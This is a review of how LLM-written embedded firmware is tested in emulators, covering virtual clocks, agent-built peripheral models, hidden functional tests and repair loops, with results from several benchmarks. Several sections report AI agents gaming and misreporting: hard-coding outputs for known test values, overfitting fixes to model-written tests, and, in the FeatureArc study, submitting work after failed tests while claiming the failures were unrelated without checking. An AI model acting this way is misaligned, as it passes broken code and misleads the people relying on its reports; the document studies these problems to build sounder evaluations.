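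LEMIX is designed for fuzzing, which means running a program on many generated inputs in the hope of crashing it. Firmware often waits in a loop until a register shows that the hardware is ready, and random inputs may take a long time to end the loop. LEMIX therefore reverses the results of conditions that depend on a register, with a 50% chance each time. In tests of 48 hours per application, this raised the number of distinct bugs found in whole programs from 3 to 10.

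Fuzzing individual functions found 11 more, for a total of 21 previously unknown bugs in 18 applications. Of two earlier fuzzers, Fuzzware found 1 and MultiFuzz found 3 in the applications they could run. One of the new bugs was in Zephyr. The size of a text buffer defaults to zero if a developer doesn't set it, and the printing function writes the first character before checking whether there is room.

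Tanksalkar and colleagues looked at 84 known memory-corruption vulnerabilities and found that none required an accurate peripheral model to trigger. But they acknowledge that checking that an application does what it is supposed to do requires a more faithful simulation. LEMIX discards everything the program writes to a register, so firmware that drives the wrong pin looks the same as firmware that drives the right one. It can also report crashes that no working sensor would cause, because it allows for an attacker who controls every register value.

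LEMIX could therefore be an extra check for memory errors in generated firmware, but it does not replace the other two approaches. It also takes some manual work. Preparing the build typically took 40 to 60 minutes per application, and fixing compiler errors and leftover assembly code took up to 70 minutes more.

A program recompiled for a PC can still be tested with realistic peripherals. ArduPilot, an autopilot for drones, has a simulated version that runs as a desktop program. ArduPilot's *SITL I2C Devices* explains how to add a simulated sensor with registers that respond to the autopilot's commands. Testing against such a sensor can catch a wrong register number, but it will miss the integer overflow described above.

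### Keeping time

A test that checks timing has to use the same clock as the firmware. In the benchmark by Xu and colleagues, a bot submitted each program to Wokwi and watched the simulated parts, but it followed the host computer's clock. A slow network connection could delay what the bot saw, so every state that a test checked had to last at least two seconds. Xu and colleagues chose this minimum after repeating a sample of tests ten times. The minimum rules out many useful tests, such as checking whether the tank's pump stops 1000 ms or 1500 ms after the last message.

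Their paper also shows how an unreliable clock can affect a test's result. One program by Claude 3.7 Sonnet counted a button press if the button was down and more than 150 ms had passed since the last press it counted. The simulated press was supposed to last 150 ms, but this was hard to time exactly, and a press that ran slightly long would count twice. The program is faulty, since people often hold a button for longer than 150 ms, but a test with a press of that length may catch the fault on one run and miss it on the next.

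A virtual clock solves the problem because it measures time by the emulated chip's progress. An Arduino Uno runs at 16 MHz, so one simulated millisecond passes for every 16,000 cycles avr8js counts, however long the host computer takes to run them. Zhao and colleagues schedule all test actions on this clock. At the time set for each action, the system pauses the processor, presses the button or reads the display, and then resumes the processor. The same program and actions therefore give the same result on a fast or slow computer.

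Renode derives its clock from the number of instructions the simulated processor has executed. According to Renode's *Time framework*, the processor executes 100 million instructions per second by default, so a millisecond is 100,000 instructions. Renode treats all instructions as equally long, but on a real chip some take longer than others.

When several boards are running, Renode gives each of them the same short interval of virtual time, called a quantum, and waits until all have finished it. Messages between boards pass in the pause before the next quantum. The boards' clocks therefore never differ by more than one quantum. Renode normally slows down when virtual time runs ahead of real time, but the user can turn this off. On a fast enough computer, a test of a one-hour timeout may then take a few minutes.

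The same method can synchronize firmware with a detailed physical simulation. In VirtMCU, a system by Refract Systems, QEMU pauses at the end of each interval until a physics engine has calculated what happens next. The virtual clock stops during the pause, so the firmware runs as if there were no delay, even if the calculation takes ten seconds.

The test also needs a sensible starting time. An emulator's clock normally starts when the chip receives power, before the start-up code runs. Zhao and colleagues measured the time until the application begins at 4 microseconds on the AVR chips, 0.3 to 2.3 ms on the nRF52840 and 402 to 502 ms on the ESP32-S3, which has a longer start-up sequence. A simulated button press 100 ms after power-on would therefore reach a running application on the AVR chips and the nRF52840, but would arrive during start-up on the ESP32-S3.

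The test clock therefore starts at the application's first function, which is `setup()`, `main()` or `app_main()` depending on the framework. The build tools automatically add a small piece of code that sends a signal just before that function runs. The emulator then sets the test clock to zero and deletes the messages printed so far. The remaining differences between platforms are below 20 microseconds, so a single test can serve all six combinations of chip and framework.

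Starting the test at `app_main()` makes the comparison between platforms fair, but it leaves the half-second start-up period untested. On a real ESP32-S3, a relay may be connected to a pin that the program hasn't yet configured. If the relay switches on a motor during start-up, the test won't detect it.

### Building the peripheral models

Developers have to write a simulation model for every sensor and display, usually from a datasheet of dozens or hundreds of pages. They save work by leaving features out. Renode's guide tells them to implement only the registers that existing software uses, since they can't test the others. That is sensible for known software, but a language model may write firmware that uses a different register, and the missing feature will make correct code fail. Tools can generate part of a simulation model. One of Renode's tools generates the code for the register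 layout from a machine-readable list, but a developer still has to add the behaviour.

Zhao and colleagues gave most of this work to language models. One agent searches for datasheets, photos of the component and open-source driver libraries, which contain code for operating it, and a person picks the right ones. A second agent combines these into a specification with tables of pins, registers, commands and timings, and points out anything ambiguous. A person then approves the specification. The driver libraries matter because datasheets are often unclear about start-up sequences and default settings, and the libraries already work on real components.

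The main danger at the next stage is that an agent misreads how the hardware behaves and repeats the mistake in both the hardware model and its tests. Suppose a sensor sends the high byte first, but the agent writes a model that sends the low byte first and a test that expects that order. The test passes, and the simulator then rejects correct firmware and accepts firmware with the same mistake.

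To make this less likely, the system divides the work among three agents. A builder writes the model from the specification. A tester, which can't see the builder's code, writes its own tests and runs the unmodified driver libraries against the model. A reviewer then compares the model and the tests with the specification. The builder was GPT-6.1 Sol. The reviewer was Gemini 3.8 Flash, which is less likely to make the same mistakes because it comes from another company.

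If only the builder has misread the byte order, the tester's checks will fail. If both have misread it, a driver library that expects the high byte first will produce an absurd temperature. The library is the better safeguard because its developers could try it on real sensors. However, it checks only the functions it uses, so an error in the specification about anything else can still reach all three agents.

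The simulator and the firmware under test could also share an error. GPT-6.1 Sol built the peripheral models, and Zhao and colleagues used them to test its own firmware along with that of seven other language models. If GPT-6.1 Sol misreads a datasheet the same way in both tasks, its faulty firmware will pass. Comparison with physical boards is the natural check for this, and in a sample of 60 programs, the verdicts from simulation and hardware differed for only one.

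To find further faults, fresh agents try to solve each new task without seeing its tests, and another agent decides whether each failure comes from their code, the test or the simulator. On the first chip, 52 of the 58 resulting corrections were to the tests. Moving the tasks to other chips mainly revealed gaps in the simulator, including errors in how QEMU and Renode handled timers, pins and buses. After each move, the system reruns its earlier tests to check that corrections haven't broken other components.

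Zhao and colleagues timed the process for 16 components and 26 tasks. On the first chip, each task took the agents 66 minutes and cost $7.94, including the component model. Each additional chip or framework added 30 minutes and $1.97. All six versions of a task therefore cost just under $18 and took about three and a half hours of computer time.

People spent only 4.6 minutes per task, 2.0 on the sources and the specification and 2.6 on wiring up a real circuit and trying the reference firmware. The 2.0 minutes are few enough to raise doubts about the review. The reviewer spent an average of 95 seconds on each component's specification, which had about 68 rows on average (1,085 in total). That is 1.4 seconds per row, and the reviewer also had about four open design questions to settle in that time. Nobody can compare 68 register settings with a datasheet that quickly, so the reviewer must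 have relied largely on the agent to point out the doubtful ones. A misreading that the agent was confident about would probably get past this review and would have to be found through the driver library or on the physical board.

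## What a functional test does to the device and what it observes

Just running a program on simulated hardware doesn't show whether it works. An automated functional test is a script that applies the stimuli and checks the assertions the same way every time.

### A test in six steps

Zhao and colleagues build their tests from three operations. `set` changes a continuous quantity such as temperature or light. `do` triggers an event, such as a button press or an incoming network message. `assert` checks that a condition holds. Each operation has a time on the virtual clock.

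Suppose a thermometer should take a reading when somebody presses a button, show it, and turn on an alarm light if it is above 30 °C. The example test mentioned earlier suits such a device. With one extra check added at 0.5 seconds, it runs like this:

1. Load the compiled firmware into a fresh simulation and start it.
2. At 0 s, set the temperature sensor to 31 °C.
3. At 0.5 s, assert that the pin of the alarm light is low.
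4. At 1 s, press the button.
5. At 2 s, assert that the display reads "31", that the alarm pin is high and that the serial port has printed "31 °C".
6. At 2.5 s, assert the same three things again.

The program passes only if all seven assertions hold. If it updates continuously instead of waiting for the button, it fails at 0.5 s because the alarm is already on. If its conversion formula is wrong, it fails at 2 s because the display and the serial line show the wrong number. If it never initialises the display, it also fails at 2 s, even if the serial output is correct. The repeated check at 2.5 s detects a program that shows the right value briefly and then overwrites it.

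Xu and colleagues also require every check to pass, arguing that an embedded system has to meet all of its user's requirements.

The test steps name components instead of pins, which also helps one test work on several chips and frameworks. A separate wiring file for each board maps the components to that board's pins. Zhao and colleagues get their 598 tasks from 117 task descriptions this way.

The fresh simulation in step 1 matters most when a device stores data elsewhere. Suppose an agent tests an early version that uploads "31" to a database, then breaks the upload in its final version. If the old record is still there, an assertion that the database contains "31" will still pass. Zhao and colleagues therefore reset the components, databases, message brokers and simulated phone before every run.

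Developers can write similar scripts for their own projects. The sample script in Wokwi's *Automation Scenarios* presses a button, waits 500 ms and then waits for the text "Button 1 pressed" on the serial line. Scripts can also check the value of a pin. Wokwi still labels the format as alpha and warns that it may change.

### Hiding the test from the model

A model that is given the test can write a program that passes it without solving the task. For the test above, the program could wait for the button and then show "31", print "31 °C" and turn on the alarm, all without reading the sensor. Adding a second temperature to the test would catch this program, but a model given both temperatures could write a special case for each.

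Zhao and colleagues keep the agent and the simulator in separate containers. The agent gets a description of the required behaviour, a table of pin connections and the build tools. The hidden test, the full circuit and a working reference program stay outside its container. The agent can write and run its own tests, but the simulator returns only the console output and the component states that the agent asked for.

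If the test is hidden, the task description has to state everything the test checks. A thermometer that prints "31.0 C" may work well, but it fails step 5, which is fair only if the description specified the output format. García-Carrasco and colleagues require every hidden check to trace back to a stated requirement. For each task, they first write a control plan with the intended behaviour, safety limits, abnormal cases and acceptance criteria, and then derive both the description and the hidden tests from it. The description and tests should then agree, although an error in the plan will end up in both.

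An agent's own tests can't replace hidden ones, because the agent may overlook the same requirement in the program and in the tests. In the tank task, for example, it may check only that the pump turns on below 30 and off above 80, see both tests pass, and submit a program that does the wrong thing between those levels or after a timeout. García-Carrasco and colleagues call such passing results "false greens".

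### What a test can read

The thermometer test reads a display, a pin and a serial line. Simulators can also expose registers, bus traffic and the messages that reach a server. Each of these reveals some faults and misses others:

| What the test reads | A fault it can reveal | A fault it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Text the program prints | the program crashes before printing | the lamp stays dark although the text reports it as on |
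| A register | a wrong configuration bit | a circuit that needs the opposite polarity |
| The voltage on a pin | an output that never switches | a wrong number on the display |
| The contents of a display | a wrong conversion or digit code | an upload that never happens |
| Bus traffic | a wrong address or register number | a wrong conversion after the bytes arrive |
| Data at a server or phone | a message that never arrives | a wrong local display |

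Registers and pins are easy to confuse, and a test that checks only a pin's output register can pass when the pin is set up wrongly. On an AVR chip, a program can write a 1 to that register without configuring the pin as an output. The register then contains the expected 1, but the chip connects the pin to the supply only through a weak resistor, so a lamp attached to it barely glows.

A strict test of bus traffic can instead reject correct programs. One program may read two bytes from a sensor in a single transfer, while another reads them separately. If the sensor allows both, the user won't notice the difference, but a test that expects one particular sequence will fail one of the programs. This raises *f*, the chance of rejecting a good program. Bus traffic is more useful for finding out why a reading is wrong than for deciding whether the device works.

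It is usually better to judge a program by the output that the user cares about. For a display, that is what appears on the screen, and Espressif lists screenshot checks among the uses of Wokwi with Espressif's testing tools. For wireless tasks, Zhao and colleagues query the database, the message broker, the web server or the simulated phone. A program may print "upload successful" after receiving an error from the server, and only a query will show that the data is missing.

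### Why printed text misleads

Printed text is the easiest output to check because it doesn't require a model of a display or a circuit. According to Espressif's documentation, the ESP-IDF command that runs a program in Wokwi has an option to end the run successfully as soon as a chosen text appears, so this check won't catch a crash that happens afterward.

*AutoEmbed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a development system that tests programs using the text they print. A language model writes the program and adds debugging messages to it. The system flashes the program onto a physical board, collects the messages and asks a language model whether the steps ran in the right order and followed the right logic. If they didn't, the first model revises the code and the cycle repeats. At the end, the system removes the debugging messages and flashes the cleaned program. The description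 of the method includes no further check of this final version, even though removing the messages can change its timing.

The paper's worked example has a fault that this method should miss. The program has to turn on an LED when the temperature is above 30 °C. The first draft sets the pin low in that case, which leaves the LED off, but the next line prints "LED turned ON". The paper's log at 32 °C reads "LED turned OFF", so the checking model flags the mistake. The code shown can't have produced that log, because at 32 °C it would have printed "LED turned ON" while the LED stayed off, and the log would have looked correct.

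Accurate messages can hide a fault too. The faulty light-sensor program described earlier never switches its sensor into ultraviolet mode. When Zhao and colleagues run it without changing any inputs, it repeatedly prints "UV: 0, AL: 45000", where AL is ambient light. Zero is the correct ultraviolet reading in an ordinary room, so a careful engineer reading this log would also find nothing wrong.

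The fault appears once a test supplies ultraviolet light. At 0 ms, the agent in this example sets the ultraviolet input to 1500 and the ambient light input to 49380. Two seconds later the program prints "UV: 0, AL: 49380", where only the ambient reading matches its input. With the control bit corrected, the program prints 1500 and 49380.

A test could also find this fault without any light by reading the sensor's mode register, but whoever writes that test has to know the correct bit and could misread the datasheet just as the agent did. They can write a test that supplies light and checks the number without knowing anything about the register.

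A similar task from Yang and colleagues is an alarm that should turn on an LED and a buzzer when the ultraviolet index is above 5. On an indoor board without an ultraviolet lamp, the index stays near zero, so nobody can tell from the log whether the alarm works. Most devices have this problem to some degree. Of the 117 task descriptions by Zhao and colleagues, 106 involve an input such as a sensor, a button or a message from another device. A log recorded while the inputs stay the same covers only a small part of what these devices should do.

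Zhao and colleagues also found that between 24.9% and 37.6% of the programs that passed AutoEmbed's self-check failed the hardware tests, depending on the microcontroller. The failure rate reported earlier for all programs that compiled was only slightly higher, at 29.0% to 38.7%. If the two ranges cover the same programs, and the ends of each range belong to the same chips, the self-check accepted broken programs at 81% to 95% of the rate at which it accepted working ones. This is probably partly because AutoEmbed revises each program until its log looks right, which leaves the faults that don't appear in the log.

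Yang and colleagues report much better scores for their own system, with a coding accuracy of 95.7% and a completion rate of 86.5%. But coding accuracy is the share of library calls that match a reference, including their parameters, and a task counts as complete when all of its calls match. A program can therefore count as complete and still turn the LED on at the wrong temperature.

### Reading the components in EmbedBench

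In EmbedBench, a 2025 Wokwi benchmark by Xu and colleagues, a bot operates the buttons and sliders and reads the state of the simulated components, so that the test does not rely on printed text.

The benchmark has 126 cases and nine types of component. Seven are the main types: LEDs, colour LEDs, push buttons, seven-segment displays, LED bars, sliders and servo motors. Each case uses one, two or three of the main types. There are 7 + 21 + 35 = 63 ways to choose them, and the benchmark has two cases for each. Two volunteers with embedded programming experience wrote each case and two others reviewed it. Every case has three to five tests and a reference program that passes them all.

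In one case, a display starts at 0 and each button press adds 3, keeping only the last digit. The tests check the display after one, two, three and 20 presses, but not after the fourth, which is the first to take the total past 9.

DeepSeek-R1 was the best model in 2025, solving 55.6% of the cases at the first attempt when given the circuit and 50.0% when it also had to design the circuit. Xu and colleagues also asked models to port working Arduino projects to other boards. The best score was 73.8% for MicroPython on a Raspberry Pi Pico, but only 29.4% for ESP-IDF on an ESP32, where many programs didn't compile.

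These scores are now largely out of date. Zhao and colleagues applied the same generation methods to their own Arduino tasks with three models from 2026. With one round of compiler repair, the average pass rates were 77%, 83% and 90%, as reported earlier. Easier hardware is unlikely to explain the improvement, since the newer tasks also include bus sensors and wireless connections. Pass rates on one chip, the nRF52840, were still only 34% to 72%.

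The faults that Xu and colleagues found are still useful examples of what a test has to observe. Of 116 errors on tasks with a seven-segment display and a given circuit, 48 came from wrong codes for the digits. Each code is a number whose bits turn the seven segments on or off. The table mentioned earlier gives both 0 and 9 the code 0x90. It also has the wrong code for 2, 0xA2 instead of the usual 0xA4, so the display lights the lower right segment rather than the upper right one. If this program also printed its count, the text would be correct while the display showed a 9 instead of a 0.

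Many models included a suitable digit table but didn't adapt it to the circuit. In the displays used here, a segment lights up when its pin is low. Other displays light a segment when its pin is high, so they need every bit in the table inverted. DeepSeek-V3 included a digit table in 42 of its 45 programs for these displays but adapted it correctly in only 7, and only 3 of the 45 passed.

Button handling caused 43 of 108 errors on tasks with push buttons. The metal contacts of a button bounce for a few milliseconds, so the pin can change several times during one press. Firmware has to "debounce" the signal by treating these changes as a single press. Many programs did this badly, like the one described earlier that counts a long press twice. Xu and colleagues recommend storing the button's previous state and counting only a change from released to pressed. The printed text can also hide this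 fault, because a log that shows "button pressed" twice looks correct unless the reader knows there was only one press.

### Testing the logic without the hardware

Much of the code in a device is decision logic that never reads or writes a hardware register. A developer can compile that part for a PC and test it there by calling its functions directly.

García-Carrasco and colleagues test each program's logic on a PC before running it in the QEMU emulator. Their hidden tests check, for example, that the tank controller keeps the pump on in the middle range and turns it off after the timeout. Only programs that pass run in QEMU with the simulated tank, so a failure there is more likely to come from the program's timing, the commands it sends or how it handles the tank's changing level.

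*RealEmbedBench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on this part of embedded software. It tests six models on 5,142 samples collected from open-source code. Most of the benchmark doesn't test whether the code works. The 1,426 tasks that ask for a whole function, and the longer code completions, get a CodeBLEU score, which measures similarity to the original code from 0 to 1. The score is the average of four comparisons: sequences of words and symbols, the same sequences with extra weight for important words, grammatical structure, and the flow of data between variables.

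Similarity to a reference program is a poor substitute for a functional test. Changing "level < 30" to "level > 30" in the tank controller alters one character and barely lowers the similarity score, but the pump then runs when the tank is full. A correct program with a different structure can score much lower than this faulty one.

This affects the paper's main finding about state machines. A state machine describes a device as a set of states, such as "filling" and "draining", and the transitions between them. Huang and colleagues took 80 of them from real projects, with about 8 states and 14 transitions each. When turning a written description into a diagram, the five large models included 72% to 76% of the correct states and 56% to 69% of the correct transitions. Their code scored only 0.37 to 0.44 on CodeBLEU. StarCoder, a much smaller model, did worse on both tasks.

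Huang and colleagues conclude that models understand the structure of a state machine better than they can implement it. That may be true, but the numbers are on different scales, and a CodeBLEU score of 0.4 doesn't mean that 40% of the code is correct. It is fairer to compare the state-machine scores with the same models' scores for ordinary functions, which were 0.49 to 0.71. State-machine code was less similar to the original than ordinary functions were, although the tasks also differed in other ways.

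The models wrote code once from the written description and once from a correct diagram, and the diagram changed each large model's score by at most about 0.02. This also suggests that structure wasn't the main obstacle, since the diagram should have helped more if the models had been losing track of states and transitions. The remaining differences may lie in how each project names and organises its code.

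The errors are consistent with this. In a sample of 50 incorrect answers, the most common problem (38%) was a mismatch with the project's own functions and variables. One answer called a nonexistent function, `is_wifi_enabled()`, where the original code read a variable, and a compiler would have rejected the call.

Some of the other "errors" may not be faults. In 14% of the sample, the model had added unnecessary layers of states, which can leave the behaviour unchanged. In 32%, it had put a condition check in the wrong place. For example, one device must enter a disconnected state when a timer expires, and also do a factory reset if this was its first connection. The generated version checks for a first connection after changing state, rather than before as in the original. A functional test could let the timer expire on a new device and on one that had connected before, and check which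 resets. Huang and colleagues didn't run such a test, so it's unclear whether the generated version would have failed.

They did run the code for one type of task, translating functions from one operating system to another. For each of 610 pairs of functions, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote about three test cases, covering typical, extreme and invalid inputs. A translation passes if it compiles and gives the same results as the original in every test case. The five large models had average pass rates between 70% and 78%.

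Results for individual pairs of systems can rest on very little data. Huang and colleagues single out translation from HarmonyOS to RT-Thread as the hardest direction, with an average pass rate of 16.7%, but the benchmark contains only one function for it, which one of the six models translated correctly.

Tests on a PC also depend heavily on their inputs. One function reads a message from a queue and has to return one code if the queue is empty and another if the wait times out. A generated translation handled the empty queue correctly but returned a general error after a timeout. It would pass a test that used only a full queue and an empty one, and only a test case that makes the wait time out would reveal the fault.

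## Giving test results back to the model for repair

Test results can go back to the model that wrote the program so it can correct the code and try again. How much this helps depends on what the results show and whether the model detects it.

### The repair loop

A coding agent writes a program, builds it, runs it, reads the results and revises the code. Suppose an agent's first tank controller uses only the current level. The agent sends SENSE LEVEL 25 and the pump turns on. It then sends SENSE LEVEL 55 and the pump turns off, although the rules require the pump to keep its last state. The agent adds a variable that stores the last state, rebuilds the program and sends both messages again. This time the pump stays on at 55.

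The agent now has to decide whether to submit the program or keep testing. It hasn't checked what happens when the messages stop, so if it submits now, it won't find out about a missing timeout.

In some systems, a script runs the repair loop and stops it when the program passes a fixed check or after a set number of attempts. Other systems let the agent decide when to stop, within a budget. Zhao and colleagues allow 100 steps or $1 per task, and García-Carrasco and colleagues allow one hour.

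The results can come from tests the agent wrote or from the hidden tests used for the final verdict. Hidden tests are usually the better guide to what is wrong, but giving the agent their results makes the final verdict less trustworthy.

### Retries that respond only to errors

The simplest loops use only error messages as feedback. Morabito and Wu (2026), in *Autopilots Need Parachutes*, built one that uses language models to put machine-learning programs on small devices. A script compiles or runs each generated program. If that fails, the script sends the model the faulty code, the error message and the original programming guidelines, and prompts it for a corrected version. The script stops after five such attempts.

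One task was to write a program for an Arduino Nano 33 BLE that identifies fruit with a colour sensor. In 30 runs per model, GPT-4o produced a working program 37% of the time, and the other six configurations did so between 0% and 10% of the time. All of these models are old now, so their success rates are a poor guide to how well current models would do.

The results of retrying also varied widely, most clearly on a Raspberry Pi, a small computer that runs Python and is much easier to program than a microcontroller. When Morabito and Wu changed a setting to make the models' answers less random, Phi-4's success rate rose from 60% to 100%, but Qwen2.5-Coder-14B's fell from 77% to 7%. Successful runs needed from one to nearly five attempts on average, depending on the model and settings.

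Morabito and Wu also report that rearranging the same instructions in the Arduino prompt changed the success rate from 15% to 30%. This evidence is weaker because, with 30 runs per layout, the gap would be four or five successes, which could be chance.

Morabito and Wu describe a more lasting problem, which they call silent failures. Compilation and execution errors trigger the retries, so a program that runs but misreads the colour sensor may never trigger one. They scored the successful programs on their similarity to hand-written reference code. Many scored between 0.8 and 0.9 out of 1, but some differed noticeably from the reference while still running and producing output. This difference doesn't establish that those programs were wrong, but if they were, the loop had no error message to use for repair.

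### Three levels of feedback

Zhao and colleagues measured how much better agents do when they can see more than error messages. They gave eight models the same 598 tasks at three levels of feedback:

| What the agent can do | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Build the program and read the compiler's messages | 79.9% |
| Also run it on simulated hardware and read the printed output | 80.8% |
| Also change the inputs and inspect the hardware's state | 89.1% |

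Being able to run the program made almost no difference as long as the inputs stayed the same. When agents got printed output as well as compiler messages, 7.1% of all tasks changed from fail to pass, but 6.1% changed from pass to fail. The pass rate fell for 13 of the 48 combinations of model and platform.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the unchanging output misled agents into breaking tasks that had passed. A log can make broken code look correct, as the faulty ultraviolet sensor program described earlier shows, but the agents didn't damage working programs in these 6.1% of cases, because each level was a fresh attempt at the task. The 14,352 runs work out to exactly one per model, task and level. Some tasks will pass on one attempt and fail on the next by chance, and nobody can tell how many without repeated runs at the same level. About 340 runs improved and 290 got worse. That difference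 could also be chance, so printed output may not have helped at all.

The gain from controlling the inputs is much too large to be explained that way, and it appeared in all 48 combinations. It was largest when the first drafts were worst. Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the weakest model, rose from about 61% to 76% overall, and from 27% to 58% on Zephyr. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, rose from about 93% to 98.2%. GPT-6.1 Sol had also built the simulated peripherals, which may have helped it a little.

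The extra testing was cheap. GPT-6.1 Sol cost 3.2 cents per task at the highest level, and GPT-6 Luna, a small model, passed 89.0% of the tasks for about a quarter of a cent each. Without the simulator, Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash did about as well as Luna (89.5% and 90.3%) but cost roughly 30 and 70 times as much. Paying for more attempts without better feedback helped less. At the two lower levels, pass rates stopped rising near 80%, even when agents spent ten times the average cost of a compiler-only run.

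Agents with only compiler messages gained 4.5 points over the 30 steps after their first successful build. Those with printed output gained 9.5, and those with full control gained 18.2. The simulator helped less than these gains suggest. The gains with full control and with only compiler messages differ by almost 14 points, but the final pass rates differ by only 9. Agents with a simulator probably built rougher first versions because they could try them out, so some of their later gains made up for a weaker start.

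### Which faults the agents repaired

The benefit of controlling the inputs depended on the kind of input. The next table gives the share of tasks an agent passed at each higher level, out of those it had failed with compiler messages alone.

| Main input | With printed output | With full control |
|---|---|---|
| Analog sensor or knob | 29% | 83% |
| Sensor on a bus | 43% | 64% |
| Button or serial message | 34% | 63% |
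| Message from a network partner | 21% | 27% |

Some of these tasks would have passed on a second attempt anyway, so the difference between the two columns is more informative than either column alone. The difference is largest for analog inputs, where a wrong scaling constant or a reversed threshold is hard to spot until the agent can turn the knob to change the voltage.

Network tasks gained the least. Zhao and colleagues suggest that controlling the inputs adds little because connection messages and server replies already appear in the printed output. If so, printed output alone should have fixed many of these failures, but it fixed fewer than for any other input. Something else seems to make network faults hard to repair, and the paper doesn't identify it.

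Zhao and colleagues examined 309 runs in which simulator feedback led to the repair:

- In 33.0%, changing an input exposed a reversed threshold or pin polarity.
- In 27.2%, varied inputs exposed an error in operating a component, such as a wrong register address, bit or conversion formula.
- In 25.6%, the agent worked through runtime errors over several rounds.
- In 14.2%, it found the fault by reading something other than printed text, such as a display or the state of an LED.

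The pass count rose by about 440 between the lowest and highest levels, so at least that many runs changed from fail to pass. The 309 therefore leave out at least 130 of them, probably because the new attempt was already correct before the agent learned anything from the simulator.

### Why agents submit broken programs

At the highest level, 501 runs still failed for reasons other than the test set-up. Agents had run the simulator with changed inputs in 96.8% of these runs, so lack of testing was rarely the cause.

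In 43.1% of the failed runs, or about 216, the agent overlooked a fault that was visible in the simulator output it had requested. In another 34.9%, the agent tried only ordinary inputs and never the one that made the program fail. A further 18.8% ran out of steps or money, so a bigger budget would have directly helped fewer than one in five of the failed runs.

The 43.1% are the most surprising, because these agents already had a running program, a suitable input and an output that was wrong. An assertion would have failed automatically, but an agent that reads a log has to notice the mismatch itself. Agents might do better if they wrote down the expected output before each run and had a script compare it with the actual output. Zhao and colleagues didn't test this approach, and it wouldn't help if the expected output were wrong.

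An agent's decision to submit a program is a check, so it has a false acceptance share, the proportion of accepted programs that are broken. Excluding runs that hit the budget, agents submitted about 407 broken programs. If none of the approximately 4,260 working programs came from runs that hit the budget, about 9% of the programs agents chose to submit were broken. With compiler messages alone, the share was about 20%.

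Agents also misjudge their own work on ordinary software. In *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), ten agents developed features in stages, each building on the agent's earlier code. The agents could write and run their own tests but received no results from the study's hidden tests. In 73.8% of the stages, the agent's last test run passed. Only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests of the new behaviour, compared with 50.4% of all stages.

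These figures imply that the agents' final test run passed in about 77% of the correct stages and about 70% of the incorrect ones, so *m*, in the earlier notation, was about 0.7. The tests were barely better than a check that accepts good and broken programs at equal rates. The tasks were difficult and an error in one stage often spoiled the next, so these numbers don't carry over to a small firmware task.

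Agents also submitted work after a failed test in 367 stages. In 321 of these, the agent stated that the failure was unrelated to its changes or had existed before them. It could have checked this by running the same test on the code from before the stage, but did so in only 23 cases. Some of the 321 explanations were probably right, since 45.2% of the stages that ended on a failed test passed the hidden tests of the new behaviour.

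### Telling the agent what failed

García-Carrasco and colleagues tested whether agents do better when the hidden tests guide them. The first two of their five control tasks are the tank and the heated chamber. The third is a pressure vessel that must stay vented while its door is open, and the fourth is a tank that must be filled and heated in the right order. The fifth and hardest is a filter tank that goes through several timed stages and must start again if the water turns cloudy.

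Seven models attempted each task three times under four conditions, for a total of 420 runs. In the first condition, the agent had no testing tools and one submission. In the second, it could write and run its own tests before its one submission. The third let it resubmit, but told it only whether the hidden tests had passed. The fourth also returned details of what had failed. The table shows how many of 15 runs passed:

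| Model | No testing tools | Own tests | Pass or fail | Failure details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 14 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10 | 8 | 12 | 11 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 8 | 9 | 9 | 12 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 4 | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All seven (of 105) | 37 | 39 | 48 | 56 |

Qwen3.5-35B-A3B is the clearest case of a model that can repair its code but can't detect when it needs repair. Running its own tests didn't increase the number of tasks it passed. Telling it that a submission had failed doubled that number from 4 to 8, and adding details of the failure raised it to 10. Too little testing doesn't explain this, because the model ran its own tests an average of 16 times per run. GPT-5.4 ran its tests fewer than three times per run on average and passed 14 of 15 tasks.

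García-Carrasco and colleagues calculate that, with only 15 runs per condition, the smallest difference they can reliably detect is about 44 to 49 percentage points, or roughly seven runs. Even the rise from 4 to 10 is smaller than that. By an exact test, a gap at least that large would occur about 7% of the time if the conditions made no difference. Differences of one or two runs, such as GPT-5.4-mini's drop from 10 to 8, are too small to show an effect on their own.

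The totals for all seven models are more informative. Agents passed 39 of 105 runs with their own tests and 56 with failure details, a gap that would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. But the details may not explain the gap, because agents in the last two conditions could also submit more than once, which gave them more chances to pass. The fairest comparison is between those two conditions, and the difference between 48 and 56 passing runs is too small to settle whether the details helped.

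Giving agents the means to test their own work raised the total only from 37 to 39. This seems to contradict the gain that Zhao and colleagues found from controlling the inputs. The models may explain some of the difference, since five of the seven were small enough to run on a single graphics card, and García-Carrasco and colleagues ran them with step-by-step reasoning switched off. The control tasks also depend less on unfamiliar components and more on timeouts and sequences, so an agent has to think of the right case before it can test it.

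### Fitting the program to the tests

If the tests used to accept a program also guide its repair, the program can pass them without meeting the requirement. For example, if a failure message states that the tank's pump should have been on at 55, the model can add a special case for 55, just as if it had seen the test.

Letting a model resubmit makes a broken program more likely to pass, even if the model doesn't tailor its code to the tests. Suppose a test suite misses one broken program in ten (*m* = 0.1) and a model submits ten different broken versions. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one version passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. With a limit of two submissions, it is 19%. Successive versions usually share faults, which lowers these chances, but feedback raises them because each revision concentrates on whatever the tests detected.

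*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) measured how often bug fixes in Python projects passed a model-written test but failed the developers' tests. A model wrote a test from each bug report, and the fixes were then checked against hidden tests written by the projects' developers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's first fix passed the generated test for 229 bugs, but 50 of those fixes (21.8%) failed the hidden tests. For the remaining 220 bugs, a loop revised the code or the test for up to 15 rounds. This produced 22 more fixes that passed the generated test, 14 of which failed the hidden tests.

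These 22 bugs were probably harder than average, which would explain part of the difference. Still, only 8 of the loop's 22 apparent successes were real. When the model couldn't see the generated test and was told only whether its fix had passed, 13 of 18 repaired fixes still failed the hidden tests. The models in this experiment are old, but newer ones can also fit their work to very limited feedback.

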